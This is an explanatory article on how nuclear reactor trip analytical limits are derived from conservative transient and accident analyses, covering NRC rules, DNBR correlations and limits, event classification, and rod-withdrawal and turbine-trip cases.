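# Deriving reactor trip analytical limits from conservative transient and accident analyses

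## What a reactor trip does and what an analytical limit is

A reactor trip, also called a scram, is the automatic rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor's chain reaction. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into the core and stop the reaction within seconds. A trip starts when a measured quantity, such as reactor power or coolant pressure, reaches a preset value. That value is based on the analytical limit, which is the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes the signal for protective action is sent. Engineers derive the analytical limit by calculating how the plant would respond to many mishaps under deliberately unfavourable assumptions and checking that a trip at that limit would come soon enough.

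Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. Several have written down levels of AI capability at which they will add safeguards or stop, and they have to justify those levels before any model has reached them. The problem is older in reactor licensing, where the American rule on trip settings dates from December 1968.

### How the reactor makes heat and loses it

The most common type of power reactor is the pressurised water reactor. Its core holds uranium fuel in thin metal tubes called cladding. Manufacturers bundle the tubes into assemblies. A core contains between 150 and 200 assemblies, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission releases heat and a few more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Power holds steady when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more.

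In the primary system, water flows past the fuel at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300 °C. It carries heat from the fuel to the steam generator, where, as the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor Systems* explains, the secondary system begins. There the heat boils a separate body of water, the steam drives a turbine, a condenser turns the steam back into water, and pumps return it to the steam generator as feedwater. The primary water also slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily than fast ones. Operators adjust the reactor's power with control rods and with boron dissolved in the primary water, both of which absorb neutrons.

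An upset can start on either side of this heat balance. Power rises if a fault pulls control rods out of the core or an error dilutes the boron. A sudden drop in water temperature also raises power, because colder water is denser and slows neutrons better. On the cooling side, the coolant pumps, which run on electricity from the grid, may stop, the feedwater may fail, or the turbine may shut off and stop taking steam. A relief valve that opens when it should not will lower the pressure and bring the water closer to boiling. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023), a draft revision of the agency's handbook for its reviewers, lists all of these among the upsets from past licensing reviews.

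If the fuel gives off heat faster than the water can remove it, an insulating film of steam forms on the cladding, which can then overheat within seconds. If the primary system as a whole gains heat, the water expands and the pressure rises towards what the vessel and pipes can withstand.

A reactor trip cuts heat production by dropping the control rods into the core. Electromagnetic mechanisms hold the rods above the core, and when the protection system interrupts their current, the rods fall in under their own weight. Fission nearly stops, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying and at first give off about 6 per cent of the earlier power. The plant therefore still needs cooling, though much less than before. Emergency pumps can supply it, powered by diesel generators if the grid has failed. Whether the fuel is damaged depends a good deal on how early the rods begin to fall.

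### Three values on one scale

A safety limit is a bound on a process variable, set in the licence, that protects the barriers against a release of radioactivity. The cladding is one such barrier and the wall of the primary system is another. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), a template for reactors from the American manufacturer Westinghouse, accordingly has two entries under this heading, one for the core and one for primary pressure. The trip setpoint is the value that technicians actually set in the instrument. The analytical limit lies between them. For a variable that rises during an upset, the order is:

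normal operation < trip setpoint < analytical limit < safety limit

For a variable that falls, such as coolant flow, the order runs the other way.

The gap between the setpoint and the analytical limit allows for instrument error, since the true value may already have passed the setpoint when the reading reaches it. The variable then keeps rising while the sensors respond, the relays open and the rods fall, so the gap between the analytical limit and the safety limit must be large enough to contain this overshoot.

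The NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings* illustrates the first gap with figures from one plant. With all its coolant pumps running, the plant trips when the instruments indicate 109.0 per cent of full power. Calibration and measurement errors could shift the trip point, and with these added, the highest true steady power at which the trip would act was 112 per cent. The safety analysis used 112 per cent as the analytical limit, which leaves 3 points above the setpoint as an allowance for instruments that read low. The analysis uses the high figure because an error in the other direction would not endanger the fuel. If the instruments read 3 points high, the plant would trip at a true 106 per cent and the owner would lose some electricity unnecessarily. Lowering the setpoint to 101 per cent would cause repeated shutdowns, because the plant runs at 100 per cent and its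 power ordinarily fluctuates.

The core safety limit in plants of this kind generally bounds combinations of power, coolant temperature and pressure. It therefore has no fixed place on the power scale alone, and the four-part ordering fits power only loosely. Reaching 112 per cent power does no damage by itself, but the analysis has to show that the fuel survives everything that follows. The ordering holds literally for primary pressure, which has its own safety limit.

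The same plant has trips on several other variables because no single measurement detects every upset in time. The power trip uses neutron flux to detect power surges too quick for temperature and pressure gauges. Other trips act when coolant flow falls below 95 per cent of its four-pump value, when primary pressure exceeds 2,400 pounds per square inch, or when steam generator pressure drops below 500 pounds per square inch. Some settings vary with plant conditions. A low-pressure trip that protects the fuel's thermal margin has a setting between 1,750 and 2,400 pounds per square inch, depending on coolant temperature. Over most of the operating range, the power trip's setpoint can be no more than 10 per cent of rated power above the currently indicated power. A surge that starts at half power therefore triggers the trip at 60 per cent or below, rather than at 109 per cent, and has less time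 to accelerate first. Operators must raise this setpoint by hand as they raise power, but it comes down automatically when power falls.

### What the regulations require

Every operating licence for an American power reactor includes technical specifications, which are binding conditions on how the plant may run. Under Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), these must include safety limits and "limiting safety system settings", which are the settings of automatic protective devices, such as the 109.0 per cent above. Where a variable has a safety limit, the licensee must choose the setting so that automatic action "will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded" (eCFR, *Technical specifications*). If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down and may not restart it until the Commission agrees. The section does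 not require this agreement after a trip that works as intended.

10 CFR 50.36 requires the trip setting to protect the safety limit, but it gives no method for showing that a particular setting does so. Engineers use the analytical limit to show this, although the phrase "analytical limit" does not occur in the regulation.

General Design Criterion 20, one of the minimum requirements for water-cooled reactors in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, covers the design of the protection system. In the part that matters for setpoints, it requires designers to make the system start the appropriate equipment, including the control rods, in time to keep the fuel within "specified acceptable fuel design limits", according to the summary in the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021). A setpoint must therefore protect both the safety limits in the licence and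 the design limits of the fuel, which overlap heavily in practice.

Some of this may change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without first obtaining an exemption. It would also add a definition of "design basis event" to the regulations. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026). The criteria were still in the regulations in late August, according to CustomsMobile's mirror of the federal text, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised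 under the same executive order. That was a different rule, on the reuse of test data from government demonstration reactors, so the July proposal was apparently still pending. Its outcome matters here because deriving an analytical limit depends on conservatism, which means assuming the worse value wherever one is unsure.

### Chapter 15 and the inputs to the derivation

Nobody can test a trip setting by letting a licensed plant run into an accident, so the evidence has to come mainly from calculation. Applicants present it in the safety analysis report, where they describe the plant and argue that it is safe. Under 10 CFR 50.36, the technical specifications derive from the analyses in this report. Its chapters follow a conventional order. In NuScale's application for a small reactor, as listed in a federal rule on CustomsMobile, Chapter 4 describes the reactor, Chapter 7 the instruments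 and controls, Chapter 15 the transient and accident analyses, and Chapter 16 the technical specifications.

Chapter 15 contains calculations of how the plant would respond to equipment failures and malfunctions. For each event evaluated, the applicant describes the possible causes and gives a timed sequence from the first fault to a stable final state, including every trip signal, rod insertion and valve opening. The applicant then compares the outcome with the event's acceptance criterion, which is the limit the result must not exceed. Reviewers also look for a list of all the protection settings the analysis relies on and the longest expected delay for each protective function.

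According to the NRC's review plan, such analyses "help to determine" the limiting safety system settings. An analyst has to assume a trip value before calculating what happens in an upset, but that value is provisional until the results have been checked. Suppose a fault starts to pull the control rods out at the plant with the 112 per cent figure. In the calculation, power climbs and the trip signal goes out when true power reaches 112 per cent. Power keeps climbing through the delay, peaks somewhat higher, and collapses as the rods fall in. The analyst then checks the worst moment for the fuel against the acceptance criterion. If the result meets the criterion, 112 per cent is acceptable for this event. If it does not, the plant needs a lower trip value, a faster trip, or tighter restrictions on normal operation.

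Once the value is settled, the plant must stay within it, because the favourable result holds only for a plant that behaves as the calculation assumed. For example, an NRC training manual explains that if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that pressure becomes a limit in the technical specifications. Regulatory Guide 1.105 applies the same reasoning to trips. The analyses assume that protective action begins when key variables pass limits that the analysts have already studied, and the NRC warns that the conclusions might not be valid if real plant conditions or equipment fall outside what the analysts assumed.

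A separate calculation determines how far the setpoint should be from the analytical limit, so that instrument error does not delay the trip until after the limit is passed. It treats the analytical limit as fixed and allows for calibration error, drift and other instrument errors. Regulatory Guide 1.105 endorses an industry standard for this calculation, but licensees may use another method if they can justify it. The history behind the guide includes operating problems caused by inadequate allowances for drift and for changing conditions around the instruments. When licensees set up formal programmes to evaluate their setpoints, they also found conflicts between the values in their calibration procedures and those required by the engineering calculations.

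The analytical limit depends on five inputs. The acceptance criterion is the point at which the analysis assumes damage begins, such as a minimum margin to the formation of a steam film on the cladding or a maximum pressure in the primary system. The events are those the trip must protect against, from upsets expected during a plant's lifetime to accidents that are not expected to happen. The starting conditions set power, temperature, pressure and flow at the unfavourable end of the range that normal operation and measurement error allow. The assumed failures remove equipment that might have helped, including the single component whose loss would do the most harm. The plant model, a set of computer programs, calculates how the event develops second by second, so the analyst can tell whether a trip at the assumed value came in time.

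## Acceptance criteria: the point at which damage is taken to begin

Reactor regulation exists to keep radioactive material away from people, but an analyst cannot easily work back from a radiation dose to a trip limit. The dose someone outside the site receives depends not only on reactor power but also on how the water boils, the strength of the cladding and the vessel, the containment building and the weather. The derivation therefore starts from a calculated condition at one of the barriers instead of a dose. According to training slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, legislation typically fixes the acceptable releases and doses, while the designer typically sets limits on the pressures, temperatures and heat fluxes that determine whether the barriers hold. Trip limits are based on the designer's variables. In a pressurised water reactor, the most important of these concerns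 how water boils on the cladding.

### Departure from nucleate boiling

Most of the coolant stays liquid, but water touching the hottest cladding can boil. Bubbles form at points on the metal, grow and break away, and cooler liquid replaces them. This process, called nucleate boiling, removes heat very well because the bubbles stir the water next to the surface.

Nucleate boiling cools the cladding well only up to a certain heat flux, the heat crossing each unit of surface per unit of time. Beyond that, liquid can no longer reach the metal. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft textbook by NRC staff, suspect that crowded bubbles block the liquid, but they call the cause "not fully understood". Heat then has to cross a layer of vapour by conduction and radiation, which carry little at normal cladding temperatures.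 The fuel pellet keeps delivering almost as much heat as before, so the cladding gets hotter until conduction and radiation can carry all of that heat. By then the surface may be too hot for water to wet, and the dry patch can spread along the rod. Engineers call this change departure from nucleate boiling (DNB), and the heat flux at which it happens is the critical heat flux.

The departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) expresses how close a spot on a rod is to this change:

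DNBR = predicted critical heat flux at that spot ÷ actual heat flux at that spot

If the predicted critical heat flux is 1.5 megawatts per square metre and the rod is giving off 1.0, the DNBR is 1.5. At a DNBR of 1, the calculation predicts DNB. Analysts compute the ratio throughout the core and keep the lowest value, called the minimum DNBR.

A DNBR of 1.5 leaves room for less than a 50 per cent increase in power. Raising the power increases the local heat flux, which is the denominator of the ratio. It also lowers the critical heat flux, the numerator, because the water is hotter by the time it reaches the spot.

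### How heated-rod tests produce a limit

No theory predicts the critical heat flux well enough for licensing, so engineers fit a formula, called a correlation, to experimental data. One example is the XNB correlation, which the NRC approved in 1983. Exxon Nuclear (1983) compared it with 714 measurements from 14 series of tests at Columbia University, on bundles representing three vendors' fuel designs.

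These tests used electrically heated rods instead of fuel. The operators raised the power by less than 1 per cent, waited for conditions to settle, and repeated this until DNB occurred. According to Kaizer and colleagues, the usual sign of DNB in such tests is a jump of 20 to 50°F (11 to 28°C) in under a second at one of the thermocouples in the rods. Exxon's testers also repeated some points to check that the bundle had not changed during testing.

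The correlation needs to know the state of the water between the rods, which the instruments do not measure directly. A computer program calculates it from the pressure, flow, inlet temperature and power. XNB then has the form

critical heat flux = (A + B × H) × correction factors

where H is the heat content of the water at that spot, and A and B are functions that include pressure and flow. The correction factors allow for uneven power along the rod, its heated length, the spacing of the grids that hold the rods in place, and the vanes on those grids that mix the water.

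At the moment of DNB in a test, the actual heat flux is the critical heat flux, so a perfect correlation would give a DNBR of exactly 1. XNB gave values that averaged 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.098. In some tests, then, DNB had already arrived when the calculated DNBR was still 1.1, and an analyst who trusted the formula would have thought the rod safe. The limit has to be high enough to make this rare. For data that roughly follow a bell curve, it is

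limit = mean + k × standard deviation = 0.985 + 1.86 × 0.098 ≈ 1.17

If Exxon had known the true mean and spread, a k of 1.645 would have covered 95 per cent of cases, and the limit would have been about 1.15. The actual limit is higher because Exxon had only a finite set of tests. The extra margin gives 95 per cent confidence that the limit covers at least 95 per cent of cases.

This 95/95 limit meets the criterion in the NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007) of at least a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hot rod in the core does not undergo DNB. The criterion applies to normal operation and to anticipated operational occurrences (AOOs), which are upsets expected one or more times in a plant's life. An applicant may instead show that at least 99.9 per cent of the rods in the core avoid the transition, an approach more typical of boiling water reactors.

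The older W-3 correlation, which Exxon had been using, has a limit of 1.30, and Westinghouse used it to draw the core limits behind its temperature trips. Both limits correspond to 95/95. XNB's is lower because the newer correlation needs a smaller allowance for its errors, not because the NRC had begun to accept more risk. Each correlation has its own limit, which can change with the conditions. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a Westinghouse reactor for licensing, W-3 has a limit of 1.30 above 1,000 pounds per square inch but 1.45 between 500 and 1,000. Two later Westinghouse correlations have limits of 1.17 and 1.14, and a filing with the NRC gives a limit of 1.13 for two from ABB Combustion Engineering.

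### How firm the 1.17 is

The NRC had the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory recalculate all 714 points with a different computer program. The laboratory got a mean of 0.996 and a standard deviation of 0.103, close to Exxon's figures. It also found that the 14 series did not appear to come from a single population. One group of series, taken alone, needed a limit of 1.21, and another needed only 1.13.

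Exxon then asked to treat the tests on newer bundle designs separately from those on older ones. The NRC staff refused because the newer tests had used only power distributions that were uniform or peaked in the middle of the rod, and the staff wanted the data to include every distribution expected over an operating cycle. Exxon next asked to drop two early series, one because its grids were unlike any in production and the other because its power was unrealistically uniform. The staff calculated that these two series alone would have required a limit of about 1.26. The staff eventually accepted a regrouping in which the worst group required a limit of 1.17. Exxon's reasons for leaving the data out look sensible, but they are engineering judgements, and the limit depends on them as well as on the statistics.

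The audit also found that Exxon's calculation often put DNB in the wrong place when a bundle contained an unheated tube, like those that guide control rods in a real core. In the experiments, DNB began beside this tube, and the reviewers noted that the error was on the unsafe side. Kaizer and colleagues explain why a correlation may still be usable when it gets the place wrong. In their example, a bundle of 25 rods is divided into 1,728 small volumes, each with its own DNBR. An analyst studying a real reactor does not know where DNB would start and can only take the lowest of the 1,728 values. The tests should therefore measure the correlation's error using the lowest calculated value too, wherever it falls.

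For the same reason, the NRC approved XNB only as part of the whole method. Users had to keep the same correction and mixing factors, use the same water-flow program and stay within the tested ranges, such as pressures from 1,395 to 2,425 pounds per square inch. For a fuel design outside the database, Exxon had to supply new tests or a justification.

Gottula (1988), in *H. B. Robinson Unit 2 Chapter 15 Overtemperature ΔT Trip Event Analysis*, used the 1.17 limit to check the trip in three events. In one, the turbine stops taking steam, the primary water heats up and power climbs to about 117.5 per cent. The control rods begin to fall at 15.5 seconds, and the DNBR reaches its minimum of 1.19 0.8 seconds later. The minimums in the other two events were 1.19 and 1.23. All three events passed, since the criterion requires only that the DNBR stay above the limit, regardless of the margin. The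 working limit is often somewhat higher than the correlation's own, because designers add allowances for bowed fuel rods and, in some methods, for a statistical combination of plant uncertainties.

### Fuel melting and coolant pressure

A rod can also suffer damage from the inside, because molten fuel could harm the cladding. Uranium dioxide conducts heat poorly, so the centre of a pellet is far hotter than its surface. The AP1000 document gives the melting point of fresh fuel as 5,080°F (2,804°C), falling by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy produced per tonne of uranium. The criterion is again at least a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the most heavily loaded rods stay below the melting point.

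Westinghouse has used a calculated fuel centre temperature of 4,700°F (2,593°C) as the limit. This is 380°F below the melting point of fresh fuel. At 60,000 megawatt-days per tonne, the melting point falls to 4,732°F and the margin shrinks to 32°F. Heavily used fuel has less fissile material left and tends to run at lower power, which makes this margin easier to maintain. For fuel used beyond 60,000 megawatt-days per tonne, the AP1000's designers instead restrict the heat produced per foot of rod.

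The criterion for coolant pressure comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code, which sorts loads into service levels. AOOs must stay within Service Level B, which usually means a peak below 110 per cent of design pressure. For a system designed for 2,500 pounds per square inch, the limit on the calculated peak would be 2,750. Plant instruments measure coolant pressure directly, whereas the DNBR and pellet centre temperature must be calculated.

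One event can threaten both the fuel and the pressure boundary, and assumptions that are unfavourable for one may be favourable for the other. In the loss-of-load analysis for Robinson, Gottula assumed that the pressure-reducing spray and relief valves would work, because lower pressure reduces the margin to DNB. An analyst has to run a separate case to test the pressure criterion.

### Why rare events may do more damage

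The criteria so far apply to AOOs. The NRC's *Introduction* (2023) to Chapter 15 of its review plan allows more damage in postulated accidents, which nobody expects during the life of the plant but designers must still provide for.

| | AOO | Postulated accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Stays within the specified acceptable fuel design limits, such as the DNBR limit | Some damage, within radiological limits; the core keeps a known shape that water can cool |
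| Peak primary and main steam pressure | ASME Service Level B | ASME Service Level C, which permits higher stress |
| Radioactive release | Ordinary radiation protection limits (10 CFR Part 20) | Graded limits based on the accident dose criteria in 10 CFR 50.34 |
| Escalation | Must not become a postulated accident without a further independent fault, or disable the primary system or containment as barriers | Must not by itself disable the systems needed to cope with it |

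The NRC's reason is that risk depends on both how often an event happens and how severe it is. All AOOs and postulated accidents should carry "about the same acceptably low level of risk". An event expected once in ten years and one expected once in ten thousand would carry equal risk if the rarer one did a thousand times as much harm. The table can only approximate this because it has just two columns for the whole range of frequencies. An upset that happens every few years has to meet the same fuel criterion as one expected once in the plant's life. The table also contains no frequencies or calculated risks that would show whether the two columns carry about the same risk.

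An older American standard, ANSI N18.2 of 1973, divides plant conditions more finely, and the *AP1000 Design Control Document* follows it. Condition I is normal operation. Condition II covers faults of moderate frequency. At worst, these cause a trip after which the plant can return to operation, and no fuel failures are expected. Condition III covers infrequent faults, in which a small fraction of the rods may fail. Condition IV covers limiting faults, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, where the main restriction is the radiation dose outside the plant.

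An event's classification can determine whether the DNBR limit applies to it. In the AP1000 document, the loss of all forced coolant flow is a Condition III event, so a few rods may fail. The NRC's plan lists loss of coolant flow among the AOOs, for which the fuel must stay within its design limits, so a low-flow trip may have to act sooner under that plan. For existing plants, reviewers use the categories in the plant's licence unless its owner proposes to change them.

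### What the DNBR criterion measures

A rod that crosses the DNBR limit has not necessarily failed. The NRC's *Fuel System Design* (2007) defines a failed rod as one that is no longer sealed and leaks radioactive material into the coolant. At a calculated DNBR of exactly 1.17, even DNB is unlikely. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, on a Westinghouse statistical method, puts the chance of DNB at 5 per cent for a rod at its 95/95 limit. It takes the chance of failure to be 5 per cent as well, because accident dose calculations count every rod in DNB as failed. Kaizer and colleagues point out that this assumption is conservative, because the temperature rise after DNB may be too small to weaken or melt the cladding.

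So the criterion measures the chance of DNB, a change in how the coolant boils. The tests quantify the margin between the limit and DNB, but the licensing method does not quantify the margin between DNB and a leaking rod. That second margin is not always large, so an analyst who has used up the first cannot count on much more. Kaizer and colleagues also warn that the temperature rise after DNB can destroy a rod "in a very short period of time".

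Adamsson and Le Corre (2011), in *On a Best-Estimate Approach to the Calculation of Dryout Probability*, raise a more general objection. They write about boiling water reactors, where the corresponding danger is that the film of water on a fuel rod dries out, and the margin is a ratio of powers. Nobody can measure this ratio directly during a transient, and in their view its scale corresponds to no physical quantity. Much the same is true of the DNBR. A rise from 1.2 to 1.4 is an improvement, but an engineer cannot tell from the numbers alone how much safer the fuel has become.

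Their answer is to calibrate the ratio against experiments. Take a set of transient tests, calculate the margin M for each one, and record only whether the rod dried out. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the constants a and b that best fit the results in

probability of dryout = exp(aM + b) ÷ (1 + exp(aM + b))

Each value of M now corresponds to a probability, whatever the scale of M. Adamsson and Le Corre expect the uncertainty to be larger in transients than in steady tests. This matters for limits such as 1.17, which analysts derive from steady tests but apply to transients. Kaizer and colleagues report that engineers have historically considered this practice conservative and have often run a few transient tests to support it. Both views could be right, since predictions for transients can be conservative on average and still scatter more widely.

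Calibration addresses the complaint about the scale, but it does not show how much margin lies between DNB and damage, because the tests record only whether the boiling changed. A criterion closer to damage would limit how hot the cladding gets and for how long. *Investigating Post-CHF Heat Transfer Behavior During Dryout and Rewet Cycles* (Moon, Allar and Duarte) reports that engineers are discussing such a "time and temperature" criterion because newer fuel materials better withstand heat and oxidation. To apply it, an analyst would have to calculate how the cladding heats up and cools after DNB, and the uncertainties in those calculations are still large.

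## Choosing the transients and accidents that a trip must cover

A DNBR limit of 1.17 is of little use until an analyst decides which upsets the fuel has to survive. The same trip value may stop one upset with room to spare and act too late in another, so the analyst needs the worst result from the whole list of events:

smallest margin = lowest value of (minimum DNBR − DNBR limit) among all the events analysed

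Adding an event to the list can reduce this margin but cannot increase it. An analyst who overlooks an event will therefore either get the same margin or overestimate it, which is unsafe.

### Building the list

The list starts from initiating events, the faults or errors that start a transient or accident. NRC reviewers check that the applicant has searched for them systematically, based on the plant's own design and site. The General Design Criteria name a minimum set of events, and an unusual site or a new type of reactor may need others. The NRC's review plan gives 23 examples of AOOs and 8 of postulated accidents from earlier reviews of pressurised and boiling water reactors.

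An event that initially lowers the reactor's power may still require a trip. A control rod that accidentally falls into the core reduces power but also distorts its distribution, so some fuel rods may carry a larger share than before. At the Robinson plant, a dropped rod can also make the turbine cut back automatically to 70 per cent of full load. The limiting case in Gottula's analysis was the drop of a rod that absorbs few neutrons. The reactor's power then falls only a little while the turbine takes much less steam, so the coolant eventually warms up. The reactor tripped after 61.1 seconds, and the DNBR reached its minimum of 1.23 a tenth of a second later.

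Each event then needs a frequency class, which can determine how much fuel damage is acceptable. In the AP1000, for example, if the control system pulls out a whole bank of rod assemblies, the event belongs to Condition II and the fuel must stay above the DNBR limit. Slight fuel damage is acceptable if only one assembly comes out of the bank, because that event belongs to Condition III.

Accidental withdrawal of a single assembly is much less likely than withdrawal of a group. Assemblies in a group share their electrical drive, so no single electrical or mechanical failure can withdraw just one at full power. That would take several wiring faults, or an operator who made repeated errors and ignored the alarms. The withdrawal raises power in the part of the core that the assembly leaves, and according to the *AP1000 Design Control Document* the plant may exceed its core limits even with a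 trip to protect it. If the designers had put this event in Condition II, they would probably have needed an earlier trip or additional protection.

The NRC's current wording on how to build the list is still a draft. In August 2023 the agency asked for comments on Revision 4 of this part of its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, and it later reopened the comment period for another 30 days. The plan's contents list, last reviewed in October 2023, includes no final Revision 4, and the latest final version there is Revision 3, from March 2007. A different text may yet replace the draft, because a presidential order requires the agency to revise all its regulations and guidance. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the final versions were due within 18 months of May 23, 2025, a deadline that passed in late November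 2026.

### Grouping events by their effect on the plant

The NRC's plan also sorts AOOs and postulated accidents into seven types, according to what they do to the plant:

| Effect on the plant | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary system loses more heat than normal | Steam flow increases |
| Primary system loses less heat than normal | Turbine trips |
| Coolant flow falls | A coolant pump seizes |
| Reactivity or power distribution changes | Control rods withdraw |
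| Amount of coolant increases | Emergency cooling starts when it is not needed |
| Amount of coolant decreases | A coolant pipe breaks |
| A subsystem or component releases radioactivity | A fuel assembly falls during handling |

Events of one type push the plant in the same direction, so an analyst can often rank them without calculating each in full. If two faults shut off the steam and differ only in how fast a valve closes, the faster closure may well produce the higher pressure. The limiting case is the one that comes closest to an acceptance criterion, and the analyst calculates it in detail. For the others, the applicant may explain in words why they are milder.

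The owner of the Robinson plant was changing how its instruments measured coolant temperature, which affected the timing of one trip. Gottula reviewed the plant's Chapter 15 events and chose the three that came closest to the DNBR limit and also depended on that trip. Designers of new reactors select events similarly. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.5* (2025), part of a preliminary safety report on a small boiling water reactor, has five groups of reactor faults but analyses only the bounding faults at power, plus one fuel-handling accident.

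A claim that one event is worse than another of a different type is harder to support. The two events start different physical processes and may call on different equipment, so NRC reviewers expect more justification. For example, the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers the American version of a large European reactor, treats the peak pressures from a rod withdrawal as less severe than those from two losses of heat removal: a turbine trip for primary pressure and closure of the main steam isolation valves for steam pressure.

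The applicant's reason is that, in a rod withdrawal, neither pressure rises much until the turbine trips, which happens only after the reactor trips. This is plausible because the turbine trip would cause the pressure rise, and it comes too late for the rise to matter much. But the argument applies only to pressure. The applicant still had to analyse the DNBR, because a rod withdrawal mainly threatens the fuel.

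### Control rods that withdraw at different speeds

Withdrawing control rods adds reactivity, a measure of how far the chain reaction is from holding steady, expressed in pcm (hundred-thousandths). A fault might add less than 1 pcm per second or more than 100, depending on how fast the rods move and how strongly they absorb neutrons. The fastest withdrawal is not necessarily the worst, because the speed also determines which trip acts and how much heat has reached the water by the time it does.

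Two trips provide most of the protection. The high-flux trip acts when the neutron flux, which follows fission power almost instantly, reaches a fixed value. The AP1000 analysis assumes a value of 118 per cent of full power. The overtemperature trip acts when ΔT, the coolant's temperature rise across the reactor vessel, exceeds a limit that varies with coolant temperature and pressure.

In one set of AP1000 cases, the reactor starts at 60 per cent power early in the core's life, when rising temperatures do least to restrain the power. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the results then vary with the insertion rate as follows:

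| Reactivity added (pcm per second) | Trip that protects the fuel | Minimum DNBR as withdrawal gets slower |
|---|---|---|
| 110 to 25 | High flux | Falls |
| 25 to 20 | Both about equally effective | Reaches a low point |
| 20 to 3 | Overtemperature | Rises |
| Below 3 | Overtemperature, but later | Falls again |

In a fast control rod withdrawal, the neutron flux reaches the trip value before much of the extra heat has left the fuel pellets. The rods drop while the heat flux at the cladding is still modest, so the minimum DNBR stays high. In a slower withdrawal, the heat flux rises along with the neutron flux, so by the time the neutron flux reaches 118 per cent, the cladding is giving off much more heat into hotter water.

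When the withdrawal is slow enough for the coolant to warm up, the overtemperature trip shuts down the reactor. At the faster end of this range, it also acts late because the temperature signal lags behind the real temperature. As the withdrawal gets slower, this lag matters less and the minimum DNBR rises. Below about 3 pcm per second, the steam generator safety valves open before the trip and remove heat. The coolant then warms more slowly, the trip comes later, and the minimum DNBR falls again.

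In the Robinson analysis of a rod withdrawal from full power, the limiting reactivity insertion rate was only 2 pcm per second, at which the overtemperature and high-flux trips coincided. Testing only the fastest withdrawal would have missed this case. The withdrawal had added about 53 pcm when the plant reached the overtemperature setpoint at 26.5 seconds. The rods began to fall at 27.2 seconds, and 0.2 seconds later the DNBR reached its minimum of 1.19, against the limit of 1.17. Gottula recalculated the transient at other insertion rates to check that 2 pcm per second was still the worst after the change to the temperature instruments.

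Because of the crossover, the analyst also has to judge the two trip values together. Raising the high-flux limit would require the overtemperature trip to handle faster withdrawals, in which its lag does more harm.

The worst insertion rate also depends on the reactor's initial conditions. For the U.S. EPR, the applicant analysed the full range of insertion rates from 25, 60 and 100 per cent power, each at the beginning and end of a fuel cycle. The plant's coolant temperature programme changes slope at these three power levels. In the AP1000 cases that start at 10 per cent power, two further trips are involved, one on the rate of flux increase and one on high coolant pressure. In some of those cases the reactor hardly needs a trip, because rising temperatures restrain the chain reaction so strongly that power would settle at about 35 per cent even with all the control banks fully withdrawn.

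The U.S. EPR analysis of a control rod withdrawal during startup begins at a billionth of full power and covers only one case, the fastest possible withdrawal. From so low a power, the highest reactivity insertion rate does produce the highest peak heat flux.

### Two analyses of one turbine trip

A turbine trip has two limiting cases because it threatens both the pressure boundary and the fuel. When the turbine's stop valves close, the steam generators take less heat from the primary water. The water expands into the pressuriser, a partly steam-filled tank that controls primary pressure, and compresses the steam.

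Analysts assume that equipment for lowering the pressure gives little or no help when they calculate the highest pressure, but that it works when they calculate the lowest DNBR. Gottula made the second assumption for Robinson's loss of load, which closes the turbine valves in the same way. In that analysis, the pressuriser's relief valves opened at 4.7 seconds and its safety valves at 8.8 seconds. The relief valves and the pressuriser's water spray held the pressure down enough to prevent a high-pressure trip, so the reactor kept running until the overtemperature trip dropped the rods at 15.5 seconds.

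The relief valves and spray therefore kept the high-pressure trip from ending the event sooner, in addition to bringing the water closer to boiling. In the plant's earlier analysis, only the DNBR sequence had ended in an overtemperature trip, so Gottula recalculated that sequence but not the pressure sequence. A plant owner who changed the high-pressure trip would need to examine the pressure sequence too.

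### Two trip parameters for CANDU reactors

The American analyses above report what happens to the fuel when the first trip acts. Canadian practice also sets a criterion for the trip that would act next. *Determination of Realistic Margins to Fuel Heatup for Slow Loss of Regulation* (Novog, Sermer and colleagues, 2008) explains how this works for CANDU reactors, a Canadian design with about 480 separate fuel channels.

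A trip parameter is a measured variable that can start a shutdown. Under regulatory guide G-144, the first trip parameter should act before dryout, when the cladding loses its covering of liquid water. If it fails to trip the reactor, the fuel may dry out, but the second parameter should act soon enough to keep temperatures within 600°C and the time in dryout under 60 seconds.

CANDU reactors also have two independent shutdown systems, either of which can stop the chain reaction. Each has its own instruments, arranged in three groups, and trips the reactor when two of the three groups signal a trip. For slow losses of regulation, in which a control fault makes power rise gradually, Canadian analysts had gone further than the guide, using a probabilistic method to show that both systems would very likely trip the reactor before dryout.

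Novog and colleagues consider dryout an "excessively conservative" criterion for CANDU reactors. CANDU fuel gives off much less heat per unit of surface than fuel in American reactors, so they regard the temperature rise after dryout as benign. They also report that experiments have shown the fuel can run for long periods after dryout if engineers allow for the combined effect of time and temperature. They note that the older bounding methods can produce results that threaten full-power operation as a plant ages.

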